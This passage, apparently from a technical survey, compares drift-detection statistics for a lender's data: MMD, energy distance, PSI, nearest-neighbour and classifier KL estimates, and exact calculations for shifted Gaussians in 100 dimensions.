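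The same cancellation occurs when variance inflation affects many variables. If each variable has variance 1 in P and s^2 in Q, the average squared distance is 2d between reference records and 2d s^2 between current records. Across the samples it is d(1 + s^2), exactly halfway between the two. The kernel is nearly linear over this short range, so γ is also almost halfway between α and β. With d = 100, s^2 = 1.1 and sigma = 14.1, α is 0.6080, β is 0.5787 and γ is 0.5932. Each within-sample average differs from γ by about 0.015, but MMD^2 is only 0.0004.

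Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, measured the power of an MMD test using 50 records per sample and 50 correlated Gaussian variables. The test detected a shift of 0.21 in every mean 91 per cent of the time. It detected a 10 per cent rise in every variance 7 per cent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. Adding a 4 per cent rise in variance to the mean shift slightly reduced the power, to 89 per cent.

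Their generalised kernel test uses α and β separately. It measures how far the pair (α, β) lies from its average over all shuffles, taking into account how the two vary together. This statistic splits into two parts,

GPK = Z_W^2 + Z_D^2.

When the two samples are the same size, Z_W is the standardised sum of α and β, which is equivalent to the MMD estimate, and Z_D is the standardised difference α - β. When the spread grows, β falls below its average over shuffles and α rises above its own, so Z_D becomes large. Exact formulas give the means and variances over all shuffles, so only the final threshold requires shuffling.

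With 50 variables and variances 11 per cent higher, the generalised test had 47 per cent power and the MMD test 6.5 per cent. For a mean shift, the generalised test did somewhat worse than the MMD test, 57 per cent against 65, because the Z_D term adds noise and no signal. With 1,000 variables and a variance change, Song and Chen report 91 per cent power for the generalised test and zero for the MMD test, but this exaggerates the difference because their MMD threshold was much too high. They set it with a bootstrap whose false-alarm rate had fallen from 4.5 per cent at 50 variables to zero at 1,000.

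The cancellation also appears in real data. Song and Chen compared where taxis from New York's JFK airport dropped off passengers on each day of January and February 2015. The gaps α - γ and β - γ were -0.061 and 0.070. The MMD test gave a p-value of 0.14, and the generalised test gave 0.03.

### Energy distance

Putting the negative distance -|x - y| in place of the kernel gives the energy distance:

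2 E|X - Y| - E|X - X'| - E|Y - Y'|.

Gao and Shao treat the energy distance and MMD in a single theory. The energy distance is zero only when P = Q, provided the average distances are finite, and its unbiased estimate uses the same pairs of records as MMD's. In the six-record example, the average distance is 5.105 between the samples, 4 within the reference sample and 6.302 within the current one. With so few records, the estimate falls below zero, at 2 × 5.105 - 4 - 6.302 = -0.09.

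The main attraction of the energy distance is that it has no bandwidth to choose. It is the limit of sigma times MMD^2 as sigma goes to infinity, where MMD uses the kernel exp(-|x-y| / sigma). Like EMD, it is measured in the units of the data, and one extreme record can change it a great deal. A single record has less influence on MMD with this kernel because kernel values never exceed 1. In one variable, the energy distance is twice the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, while EMD is the area under the absolute gap.

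Energy distance does not solve the problem with variance inflation. With many variables, pairwise distances fall in a narrow range where |x - y| is nearly linear in the squared distance, so the average distance between the two samples is again close to the midpoint of the two within-sample averages.

### Cheaper versions

The time needed to compute MMD grows with n^2, so the computation is slow with millions of records. Gretton and colleagues propose a linear-time estimate that splits the records into consecutive groups, each with two records from each sample, computes an MMD estimate for each group and averages the results. A program can do this on a data stream without storing it. The average of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, so the test needs no shuffles. But the linear-time estimate uses each record in only one group, and for n = 5,000 its standard deviation under P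 = Q is about 70 times that of the full estimate.

Block tests use larger groups. With blocks of about √n records, or 71 for the lender, computation grows like n^1.5 and the noise is about eight times that of the full estimate. Song and Chen (2021), in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, point out two other drawbacks of the existing block test. It requires equal sample sizes, and the median heuristic works poorly for it, so users have to search for a bandwidth. Their version computes both the sum and the difference of α and β within each block, and standardises them with the shuffle formulas. For 10,000 records per sample and 100 variables, it took 0.27 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the older block test with its bandwidth search. It had similar power for mean shifts and more power for variance changes.

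Random Fourier features approximate the kernel instead of skipping pairs of records. The program draws D random vectors w_j, whose entries have standard deviation 1/sigma, and D random phases b_j between 0 and 2π. It replaces each record x with the D numbers √(2/D) cos(w_j · x + b_j). On average, the inner product of two records' lists equals their Gaussian kernel value. The statistic is the squared distance between the average lists of the reference and current samples.

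Computing D = 500 features for the lender's data takes about 5 × 10^8 steps, a tenth as many as computing the kernel values. With 100 times as many records, it would take a thousandth as many. Shuffling also takes little compute, since the features stay the same and only the averages change.

However, the test compares P and Q at only D random frequencies, so a difference that appears at none of them does not affect the statistic. Yang cites a proof by Choi and Kim that the test can still achieve the best possible detection rate in less than quadratic time if the number of features grows suitably with n. In Yang's simulations, the standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.004 with 50 features to 0.001 with 1,000, and the approximate and exact tests agreed on whether there was a shift.

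The approximate MMD was 0.039 when there was no shift, while the exact one was 0.000. Nearly all of this difference comes from self-pairs, in which a record is compared with itself, although Yang attributes it to the random projection. A squared distance between averages includes self-pairs, and with 500 records and the median bandwidth they add about 2 × 0.39 / 500 = 0.0016 to MMD^2, whose square root is 0.04. Like the upward bias of the EMD estimate, this excess does not affect a permutation test, but a fixed alarm level copied from the exact statistic would be wrong.

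## Estimating KL divergence from samples

EMD and MMD can be computed directly from the distances between records. KL(P||Q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over records x from P, so computing it requires the densities p and q. If the lender knew both densities, it could average the log ratio over its 5,000 reference records, and the error would typically shrink like n^(-1/2) for any number of variables. Since it has only samples, it must estimate the densities or their ratio, usually by counting records in bins, comparing distances to nearest neighbours, or training a classifier to tell the two samples apart.

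### Counting records in bins

The histogram estimate of KL(P||Q) is the sum of p_i log(p_i / q_i) over S cells that partition the range of the data. Here p_i is the share of reference records in cell i, and q_i is the share of current records in that cell.

This sum is infinite if any cell has reference records but no current records. Such a cell can occur by chance at any sample size, so the estimate has infinite bias even if the true KL is small. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) removes the infinity by adding a constant to every count in the current sample, but the result depends on the constant. For example, if one of ten cells holds 50 of the lender's 5,000 reference records and no current ones, it contributes 0.04 to the estimate with a constant of 1 and 0.09 with a constant of 0.01.

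No method can estimate KL accurately from samples for every P and Q. Suppose P puts half its mass in a cell where Q puts either a millionth or a billionth of its mass. In both cases the lender's 5,000 current records will almost certainly miss the cell, yet the true KL differs by about 3.5. Guarantees therefore assume a bound u on the ratio p_i / q_i. With that bound, *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that an accurate estimate over S cells takes more than order S / ln S reference records and S u / ln S current records. Cutting each of ten variables into two halves gives 1,024 cells, which is manageable, but doing the same to a hundred variables gives about 10^30 cells, and S / ln S is then about 2 × 10^28.

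A permutation test can't make this estimate useful. If the variables are roughly independent, the lender's 10,000 pooled records all fall in different cells, so the estimate is infinite for the actual samples and for every shuffle. Adding a constant to the cell counts makes the estimate finite, but it is still the same for the actual samples and every shuffle, so the p-value is 1 whatever the shift.

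### The population stability index

Lenders often avoid the explosion of cells by binning one variable at a time. The standard measure in credit risk is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = the sum of (p_i - q_i) log(p_i / q_i).

The terms with p_i add up to KL(P||Q), and the terms with q_i add up to KL(Q||P). PSI is therefore their sum, the Jeffreys divergence, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out. In the home-ownership example, where the share of owners rises from 50 to 90 per cent, PSI is 0.51 + 0.37 = 0.88. An empty cell in either sample makes PSI infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010) relates to the Jeffreys divergence, stays finite because it compares each of P and Q with their average.

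Analysts usually compare PSI with fixed thresholds, which differ between sources. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats values below 0.1 as a very slight change and values above 0.2 as a significant one. The credit-risk framework calls a population stable only below 0.02 and recommends recalibrating the model above 0.10.

Neither scale takes the sample size into account. When P = Q and all B bins are well filled, PSI averages about 2(B - 1)/n. With ten bins, that is 0.0036 for samples of 5,000 and 0.18 for samples of 100. At n = 100, PSI exceeds 0.2 by chance about a third of the time. Small batches are common enough that *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tests PSI's false alarms on daily batches of 50 to 500 records. At n = 5,000, the fixed thresholds are too lax. PSI exceeds 0.007 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, but a value of 0.05 still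 counts as very slight on the first scale. A permutation threshold would adjust to the sample size.

It would not recover the information lost by binning. Merging values into a cell can lower the divergence but never raise it, so if the lender's applicants started rounding their incomes, ten wide bins would show almost no shift. PSI is computed one variable at a time, so a change only in the covariances between variables leaves every variable's PSI at the level expected by chance.

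### Comparing distances to nearest neighbours

For each reference record x_i, let ε_i be its distance to the k-th nearest other reference record, and ν_i its distance to the k-th nearest current record. The estimate that Zhao and Lai (2020) analyse in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* is

(d/n) × the sum of log(ν_i / ε_i) + log(n / (n - 1)).

A ball of radius ε_i around x_i contains k of the n - 1 other reference records, so p(x_i) is roughly k/(n - 1) divided by the ball's volume. Similarly, q(x_i) is roughly k/n divided by the volume of the ball with radius ν_i. Volume is proportional to the radius to the power d, so the ratio of the two densities is (ν_i / ε_i)^d × n/(n - 1). Taking the logarithm turns the power d into a factor, and averaging over the reference records gives the formula. Where current records are scarce, ν_i is larger than ε_i and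 x_i raises the estimate.

We can illustrate the calculation for d = 1 and k = 1 with the debts from the matching example. The reference debts are 1, 4 and 9 thousand dollars, and the current debts are 2, 3 and 13 thousand.

| Reference debt | ε | ν | log(ν / ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | -1.10 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | -1.10 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | -0.22 |

The average log ratio is -0.81, and adding log(3/2) = 0.41 gives an estimate of -0.40 for KL(P||Q). The estimate can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is. Estimating KL(Q||P) instead, by measuring from the current debts, gives 0.10. If every current debt were 10 thousand dollars higher, the estimate of KL(P||Q) would rise to 1.00.

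The number k drops out of the formula, but it still biases each density estimate. With k fixed, the logarithm of the estimated density is too high by log k - ψ(k) on average, where ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function). The excess is 0.58 for k = 1 and 0.05 for k = 10. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) stress in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* that an estimate of a single distribution's entropy needs a correction for it. The two-sample KL estimate does not, because the same excess appears in both log densities and cancels.

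A remaining problem is that ν_i and ε_i can be very different, so one density is averaged over a much larger ball than the other. *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models* (2024) uses a version that gives both balls nearly the same radius and counts the neighbours inside each. The two counts then differ, so the formula has to include the digamma terms, which no longer cancel.

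Identical records make the estimate infinite, because ε_i is zero and the log ratio is therefore infinite. That study deletes the duplicates. Adding a little noise to every record also makes the estimate finite, but leaves it distorted. With 100 standardised variables and noise of standard deviation 10^-6, one pair of identical reference records among 5,000 raises the estimate by about 0.5.

Computing the nearest-neighbour estimate takes order n^2 d steps, as computing MMD does. A permutation test can reuse the pairwise distances and only has to find the nearest neighbours again after each shuffle.

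### How the error grows with the number of variables

Zhao and Lai attribute the bias to edges when the data have sharp ones, as uniform data do, and to the tails when the density is smooth, as a Gaussian is. Near a sharp edge, the ball around a record reaches into empty space, so the density estimate is too low. The resulting bias is at most of order (log n / n)^(1/d). In the tails, records are sparse and the balls are large. The bias then falls roughly as n^(-2/(d+2)) for Gaussian tails and n^(-1/(d+2)) for tails as heavy as those of the Cauchy distribution.

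The variance falls roughly as 1/n for any d if p/q is bounded. Zhao and Lai prove that no other estimator can do much better over the same classes of distributions. At the Gaussian rate, halving the bias takes about 64 times as many records with ten variables and about 2 × 10^15 times as many with a hundred.

Their simulations, with k = 3 and up to 100,000 repetitions, match these rates in low dimensions. For two uniform distributions, the bias fell like n to the power -1.01, -0.51 and -0.34 with one, two and three variables, against predictions of -1, -1/2 and -1/3. For two Gaussians with different means, the exponents were -0.68, -0.47 and -0.36, against predictions of -0.67, -0.50 and -0.40. In the Gaussian case, p/q is unbounded, and the variance fell more slowly than 1/n, with an exponent of -0.81 for three variables.

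*Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the KL divergence between a sample and a known Gaussian, using 4, 10, 25 and 50 variables and up to 50,000 records. With four variables, setting k to the square root of the sample size gave reliable estimates from 5,000 records on. All versions of the estimator became less stable as the number of variables grew. The paper avoids this problem by treating the variables as independent, but a drift test that did the same would miss any change in the covariance between variables.

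*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) compares estimated and true KL divergence on noisy black-and-white images, for which the true value can be calculated. The estimate was reliable for images from 6×6 to 15×15 pixels, but fell further and further below the true value for larger ones.

Formulas that subtract the bias are also hard to apply. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (2026) derives one, with a single unknown parameter, for a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information, which is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. The correction is accurate even in dimension four if the true parameter is used, but the value estimated from the data is too high there, and much of the error remains.

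### When the bias moves with the shift

A test requires a statistic that changes when the distribution changes, and a poor estimate of KL can still do that. For example, if three underlying quantities determine all hundred columns of an application, the volume of a small ball grows like the cube of its radius, so the nearest-neighbour formula should multiply by 3. It multiplies by 100 instead, which makes the estimate of KL about 33 times too large. The same factor multiplies the statistic in every shuffle, so the p-value does not change.

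Other errors depend on the shift. For example, if P is a standard Gaussian with d = 100 and Q is a Gaussian with 10 per cent more variance in every variable, the true KL(P||Q) is 0.22. With n = 5,000 and k = 1, a typical reference record lies about 10 units from the centre, and its nearest neighbour is about 11 units away. The ball around the record therefore covers the middle of the cloud, and the estimator compares how much mass P and Q have there rather than their densities at the record. Q has less mass in the middle, so ν is about 2 per cent larger than ε. Multiplying by d gives an estimate of about 2.0, nine times the true value. The shuffled estimates average close to zero, so this error makes the shift easier to detect.

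If the lender estimates KL(Q||P) instead, the same effect lowers the estimate to about -1.9, although the true value is 0.23. A test that raises an alarm only for large values would miss the change, however many shuffles it used. Adding the two directions, as the Jeffreys divergence does, gives about 0.1 instead of the true 0.45, because the two errors nearly cancel. A lender who uses these estimates should therefore test both directions separately, with a stricter threshold for each, or also raise an alarm for unusually low values.

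For a mean shift, the bias lowers the estimate. If the means are a distance of 1 apart, KL is 0.5 in both directions for any d, but with these sample sizes the estimate averages only about 0.3.

Aksoy and colleagues choose k by randomly splitting one sample in two, estimating the KL divergence between the halves, and keeping the k whose average estimate is closest to zero. This calibrates the estimator for the case P = Q, which a permutation test already handles, but does not correct a bias that appears only after a shift.

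Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, also separate estimation from testing. Their test of whether data are Gaussian estimates the KL divergence between the data's distribution and the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Although in theory this statistic goes to zero for Gaussian data, they set the threshold by simulating many samples from the fitted Gaussian, computing the statistic on each, and taking the 95th percentile (for a 5 per cent test). They report accurate false-alarm rates and generally higher power than conventional normality tests, particularly in medium and high dimensions.

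### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A classifier can estimate p/q without estimating either density. The lender mixes the two samples and trains a model to output c(x), the probability that record x comes from the reference sample. With equal sample sizes the ideal output is p/(p + q), so c/(1 - c) equals p/q. The average of log(c/(1 - c)) over the reference records estimates KL(P||Q).

Another approach starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

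KL(P||Q) = the maximum over f of E f(X) - log E exp(f(Y)).

The best f is log(p/q), up to an added constant. As with EMD, f should be high on P and low on Q, but here f can be arbitrarily steep, and the second average is of exp(f) rather than f. A neural network can represent f. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) shows that KLIEP, an older method that fits the ratio directly, becomes a sample version of this formula when the log ratio is linear in its parameters.

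Without a limit on f, the estimate can be arbitrarily large. A network that outputs 50 on every reference record and 0 on every current record gives an estimate of 50, even if P = Q. As with a learned kernel, a valid test has to split the data or repeat the training for every shuffle. Ratio fits can also fail to return a usable number. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026) considers numerical stability in its comparison of 36 methods.

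Classifiers also estimate the ratio poorly when the distributions are far apart. According to *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), they typically work well for a KL below about 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) but are often severely inaccurate when the gap is large enough. The samples then barely overlap, leaving few records between them from which to estimate the ratio. In a one-dimensional example with a correctly specified model, increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. Later methods insert intermediate distributions between P and Q to make each step small. A drift test rarely needs these methods, because such large shifts are easy to detect.

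Inaccurate KL estimates can still be useful. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) compares classifier estimates with known KL values and finds the estimates inaccurate for every number of dimensions tested. Training a model to reduce these estimates nevertheless reduced the true KL for data with 1 and 10 dimensions.

### The log n limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the size of a sample limits how large a KL divergence it can certify. If a method reports a lower bound on KL(P||Q) that is correct with probability at least 99 per cent for all P and Q, then its bound from n records of Q stays below log n at least 96 per cent of the time, even if P is known exactly. For the lender's 5,000 records, log n is 8.5. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit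 for two samples from unknown distributions.

The proof compares Q with a slightly contaminated version, Q' = (1 - 1/n) Q + (1/n) P.

1. The density of Q' is at least p/n everywhere, so p/q' is at most n and KL(P||Q') is at most log n.
2. In a sample of n records from Q', the chance that none of them comes from the P part is (1 - 1/n)^n, which is at least 1/4.
3. Such a sample is indistinguishable from a sample from Q. If the method reported more than log n on more than 4 per cent of samples from Q, it would report a false bound on more than 1 per cent of samples from Q', which contradicts its guarantee.

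This result also refutes an earlier theorem that a polynomial number of samples is enough for accurate neural Donsker–Varadhan estimates. McAllester and Stratos found that the theorem's proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to a bounded variable when it should have applied it to the variable's exponential.

The log n limit applies only to guarantees that hold for all distributions. *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (Foss, 2025) proves an error bound for a trained network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay random. With m neurons and T samples, the error is very likely to be at most of order T^(-1/3) + m^(-1/2). Earlier theory had shown that a good network exists, but not that training would find it. Because of the log n limit, the constants in such a bound have to depend on P and Q.

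The limit also doesn't prevent us from detecting a shift, because rejecting P = Q takes only a lower bound above zero. A mean shift with a KL of 8.5, spread evenly over 100 standardised variables, moves each variable by 0.41 standard deviations. With 5,000 records per sample, that is about 20 standard errors in every variable, so comparing the averages would be enough to detect it.

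## Exact calculations for shifted Gaussian data

The distance between two Gaussians depends only on their means and covariances. We can therefore calculate the true distances without sampling and see how closely estimates from finite samples match them.

Let P = N(0, I) and Q = N(m, Σ). The covariance matrix Σ has the variances of the current variables on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Records drawn from Q vary independently along d perpendicular directions, and their variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ_1, ..., λ_d of Σ. P is the same in every direction, so each comparison splits into d comparisons of single variables.

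### The formulas

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, give the KL divergence between two general Gaussians. When P is standard, it becomes

KL(Q||P) = 1/2 [ |m|^2 + the sum of (λ_i - 1 - log λ_i) ].

Each term of the sum is zero at λ_i = 1 and positive elsewhere. The reverse divergence, KL(P||Q), replaces λ_i with 1/λ_i in the sum and divides the squared mean shift along each direction by the corresponding λ_i. The two divergences are equal for a pure mean shift.

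The earth mover's distance has no general closed form for Gaussians, but its squared-cost variant W2 does. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) traces the formula to four papers from 1982 to 1984. For a standard P it is

W2^2 = |m|^2 + the sum of (√λ_i - 1)^2.

The map from P to Q with the smallest mean squared distance stretches the cloud by √λ_i along each direction i and then moves it by m. The stretch moves a record with coordinate x_i by |√λ_i - 1| |x_i|, and x_i^2 averages 1, so the mean squared distance along direction i is (√λ_i - 1)^2. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) states that squared W2 is additive over independent coordinates, so these terms can be summed over the directions.

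EMD never exceeds W2, since an average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance. A lemma in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) shows that the two are equal for a pure mean shift because every distance in this family is at least the distance between the means, and moving every record by m attains that minimum.

For MMD, the difference X - Y between two independent Gaussian records is itself Gaussian, and the kernel has the shape of a Gaussian density. Averaging the kernel is then a convolution of two Gaussians, which is how *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models* (2019) derives the result. If X - Y has variance v_i and mean m_i along direction i, then

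E k(X, Y) = the product over i of (1 + v_i / sigma^2)^(-1/2) exp( -m_i^2 / (2 (sigma^2 + v_i)) ).

The value of v_i is 2 for two points from the reference distribution, 2λ_i for two points from the current one, and 1 + λ_i for one point from each. The mean term is nonzero only in the last case. MMD^2 is the sum of the kernel averages for the first two cases minus twice the average for the third. López-Montero, Álvarez-López and Matabuena (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture Models in Hilbert Spaces via Kernel Methods*, extend the formula to infinite-dimensional data such as whole curves.

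Anyone who copies such a formula should check the kernel it assumes. *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (2020) uses exp(-sigma |x-y|^2), so a large sigma means a narrow kernel. Reddi and colleagues define their kernel without the factor 2 in the denominator. Their variance-change formula fits that definition, but their mean-shift formula fits the kernel with the factor 2.

### Three shifts in 100 variables

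Tan and colleagues tested their drift detector on 100 independent standard Gaussian variables and made several small changes to them. Three of these changes make a convenient example:

- a mean shift of 0.04 in every variable;
- variance inflation from 1 to 1.05 in every variable;
- a covariance change that gives every pair of variables a correlation of 0.05.

None of the three shifts is visible in a plot of a single variable. For the mean shift, |m|^2 is 100 × 0.0016 = 0.16 and every λ_i is 1. For the variance inflation, every λ_i is 1.05. For the covariance change, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 in the direction in which all variables rise together and 0.95 in the 99 directions perpendicular to it.

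For the covariance change, KL(Q||P) = ½[(5.95 - 1 - log 5.95) + 99(0.95 - 1 - log 0.95)] = ½(3.167 + 0.128) = 1.65. About 96 per cent of it comes from the one direction that the variables share.

We set sigma^2 = 200 for MMD, which is the expected squared distance between two reference records and close to the median heuristic's choice. The mean shift gives MMD^2 = 2 × 1.01^(-50) × (1 - exp(-0.16/404)) = 0.00048. For the variance inflation, the average kernel values are 0.608039 within the reference distribution, 0.593177 within the current one and 0.600561 between the two, so MMD^2 is only 0.000094.

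The entries below are direct calculations from the formulas, not published results.

| | Every mean 0.04 | Every variance 1.05 | Every correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.080 | 0.060 | 1.65 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.54 |
| W2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| EMD | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.15 to 1.20 |
| MMD^2, in units of 0.0001 | 4.8 | 0.94 | 1.8 |

The EMD for the variance inflation is exact. Stretching every record by √1.05 moves records an average distance of (√1.05 - 1) E|X| = 0.246. No plan has a smaller average distance, because the score f(x) = |x| is 1-Lipschitz and its average differs between the two distributions by the same amount. For the covariance change, the table gives a range. The lower end is the EMD along the shared direction alone, and the upper end is the average distance records travel under the plan that minimizes the mean squared distance.

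Talagrand's inequality, which *Information Constrained Optimal Transport* (2020) builds on, provides a check on the table. When P is a standard Gaussian, W2^2 is at most 2 KL(Q||P), with equality only if Q is a shifted copy of P. For the mean shift, both sides equal 0.16. For the variance inflation, W2^2 is 0.06 and 2 KL(Q||P) is 0.12, and for the covariance change they are 2.13 and 3.29. If KL(P||Q) replaced KL(Q||P), the inequality would fail for the covariance change, because the right side would be 1.08, which is less than 2.13.

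### Why the rankings differ

The covariance change is by far the largest of the three shifts under KL and W2, but its MMD^2 is little more than a third of the mean shift's.

An approximation for small shifts explains most of this. Let D = Σ - I be the matrix of changes in the covariances, let |D|^2 be the sum of its squared entries and let tr D be the sum of its diagonal. Then, roughly,

KL = |m|^2 / 2 + |D|^2 / 4,

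W2^2 = |m|^2 + |D|^2 / 4,

MMD^2 = c [ |m|^2 / sigma^2 + ( |D|^2 / 2 + (tr D)^2 / 4 ) / sigma^4 ],

where c is the average kernel value between two reference records, here 0.61.

The variance inflation changes 100 entries of the covariance matrix by 0.05, so |D|^2 is 0.25. The covariance change alters 9,900 entries by the same amount, so |D|^2 is 24.75. In a sample of 400 records, a single correlation of 0.05 is no larger than its standard error, but KL adds up all of them. The approximation gives a KL of 6.2 for the covariance change, which is inaccurate because a sixfold variance in the shared direction isn't a small change, but it still ranks the shifts correctly.

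MMD^2 divides the covariance terms by sigma^4 but the mean term only by sigma^2, so with sigma^2 = 200 the covariance terms are reduced by an extra factor of 200. The order in the last row of the table therefore depends partly on the bandwidth. Halving sigma, so that sigma^2 = 50, gives an MMD^2 of 0.00054 for the covariance change and 0.00043 for the mean shift. This doesn't mean that the smaller sigma gives a better test, because the noise in the estimate also changes with the bandwidth.

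Comparing different distances within a column means little because they have different units. Comparing shifts along a row is meaningful for the true distributions P and Q, but it predicts which shift a test will find only if the estimate is close enough to the true value. For MMD at the median bandwidth, the estimate's standard deviation under P = Q was about 0.000017 with 5,000 records per sample, and the MMD values for all three shifts are well above that. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/n, so with 100 records per sample it is about 0.00085, larger than any entry in the row.

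### Fitting a Gaussian to each sample

The lender doesn't know m or Σ. One option is to estimate them from the two samples and put the estimates into the formulas. Caron and colleagues did this after compressing the data. They simulated 500 records of 100 variables that depended on two hidden factors, fitted a model that recovers the factors, and computed the distances between the fitted two-dimensional Gaussians. The current data had their factor means moved by up to one standard deviation. For the larger moves, every distance they tried reached an AUROC of about 95 per cent. (AUROC is the chance that a batch with a shift gets a higher score than a batch without one.)

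Without the compression, a Gaussian in 100 variables has 5,150 parameters to estimate, made up of 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. When P = Q, the KL divergence between two fitted Gaussians averages about the number of parameters divided by n. For the lender's 5,000 records this is 1.03, or 13 times the true KL of the mean shift in the table. A permutation threshold would account for this upward bias, but the shift would still have to be large enough to detect against the random variation in the estimate. With 100 records or fewer per sample, the fitted covariance matrix has no inverse, and the fitted KL is infinite.

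### What the distances between records respond to

The matching estimate of EMD and the nearest-neighbour estimate of KL use interpoint distances and don't assume Gaussian data. These distances are large in 100 dimensions. Two reference records are typically 14.1 apart, give or take 1, and even among 5,000 records, a typical record's nearest neighbour is about 11 away. The true EMDs in the table lie between 0.25 and 1.2, so most of the computed EMD doesn't come from the shift. It is more useful to look at how the shift changes the interpoint distances.

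Take one reference record X and one current record Y. Their difference has mean -m, and since the records are independent, the variance of each coordinate of X - Y is the sum of the two variances. The expected squared length of a random vector is its squared mean plus its total variance, so

E|X - Y|^2 = |m|^2 + (the sum of the reference variances) + (the sum of the current variances).

*On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) uses the case of equal variances to estimate the bandwidth the median heuristic will choose. With no shift and d = 100, the formula gives 200.

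Raising every mean by b increases the expected squared distance by d b^2. This is second order in b, so a shift half as large has a quarter of the effect. Raising every variance from 1 to 1 + a increases the expected squared distance by d a, which is first order in a. Changing the correlations has no effect, because the formula contains variances but no covariances. The increases for the mean, variance and correlation shifts are 0.16, 5 and 0.

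| | Every mean 0.04 | Every variance 1.05 | Every correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared distance, reference to current | 200.16 | 205 | 200 |
| Expected squared distance, current to current | 200 | 210 | 200 |
| Rise in a typical distance, reference to current | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0 |

These figures, also calculated directly, reverse the order of the earlier table. The variance inflation has the smallest true EMD but changes the typical distance about 30 times as much as the mean shift does. The covariance change has the largest true EMD but does not change the expected squared distance.

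For EMD this argument is a heuristic, because the estimate uses matched pairs and not typical ones. Some of it becomes exact if the matching minimises squared distances. Moving all current records by m then adds the same amount to the total squared distance of every matching, so the best matching stays the same and its average squared distance rises by exactly |m|^2 in expectation. The variance inflation raises this average by somewhat less than 5, for instance by about 3.6 if the matched pairs have an average squared distance of 144. The covariance change may move matched pairs a little closer or further apart, even though the average over all pairs is fixed.

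The rise also has to be compared with a baseline, which a permutation test gets from shuffled samples. If the two samples are of equal size, each shuffled sample is on average half reference and half current records. A quarter of the pairs across two shuffled samples are then reference with reference, a quarter are current with current and half are mixed. With the variance inflation, their expected squared distance is (200 + 210)/4 + 205/2 = 205, the same as in the actual data, so the threshold includes the whole first-order rise. If the pool contains twice as many reference records as current ones, the shuffled value is 203.3, which is 1.7 below the actual value.

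A test keeps the full rise in distance if it compares the distance between reference and current data with the distance between two separate sets of reference data. Tan and colleagues built their detector this way. With EMD, it missed the mean shift 89 per cent of the time but never missed the variance inflation.

MMD and the energy distance subtract the within-sample averages. In the squared distances, this cancels the variance effect, as in the earlier variance inflation example, and leaves 2|m|^2 from the mean shift. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) proves what this implies for the power of both tests when d is large.

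### The same argument for nearest-neighbour KL

The nearest-neighbour estimate of KL(P||Q), an average of d log(ν/ε), already includes a baseline because ε is measured within the reference sample. If we assume, again as a heuristic, that nearest-neighbour distances change in the same proportion as typical ones, the estimate should be about (d/2) log(E|X - Y|^2 / 200).

For the variance inflation, the heuristic gives 50 log(205/200) = 1.2, while the true KL(P||Q) is 0.059. For the mean shift it gives 0.04, half the true value of 0.08. In the earlier example with variances 10 per cent higher, the heuristic predicts 2.4 and the estimate with 5,000 records was about 2.0, which gives an idea of the heuristic's error. So the estimator can be very good at detecting a change in spread even when it overestimates the KL by a factor of about 20, but it barely responds to a mean shift whose true KL is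 larger.

The rule is least reliable for the covariance change, where it predicts zero. The squared distance between reference and current records still averages 200, but its standard deviation rises from 28.3 to 29.1 because the data now vary much more in one direction than in the others. Nearest-neighbour distances come from the lower tail of this distribution, so a change in its shape can alter them even when the average stays the same.

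A tail approximation gives a squared distance of about 147 from a reference record to the closest of 100 current records, and the covariance change lowers this by about 0.8. That would reduce the estimate of KL(P||Q) by about 0.3, although the shift raises the true divergence by 0.54. The detector of Tan and colleagues raises an alarm for changes in either direction, so it can react to such a drop. With KL, it missed this shift only 5 per cent of the time.

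## Theorems about power in high dimensions

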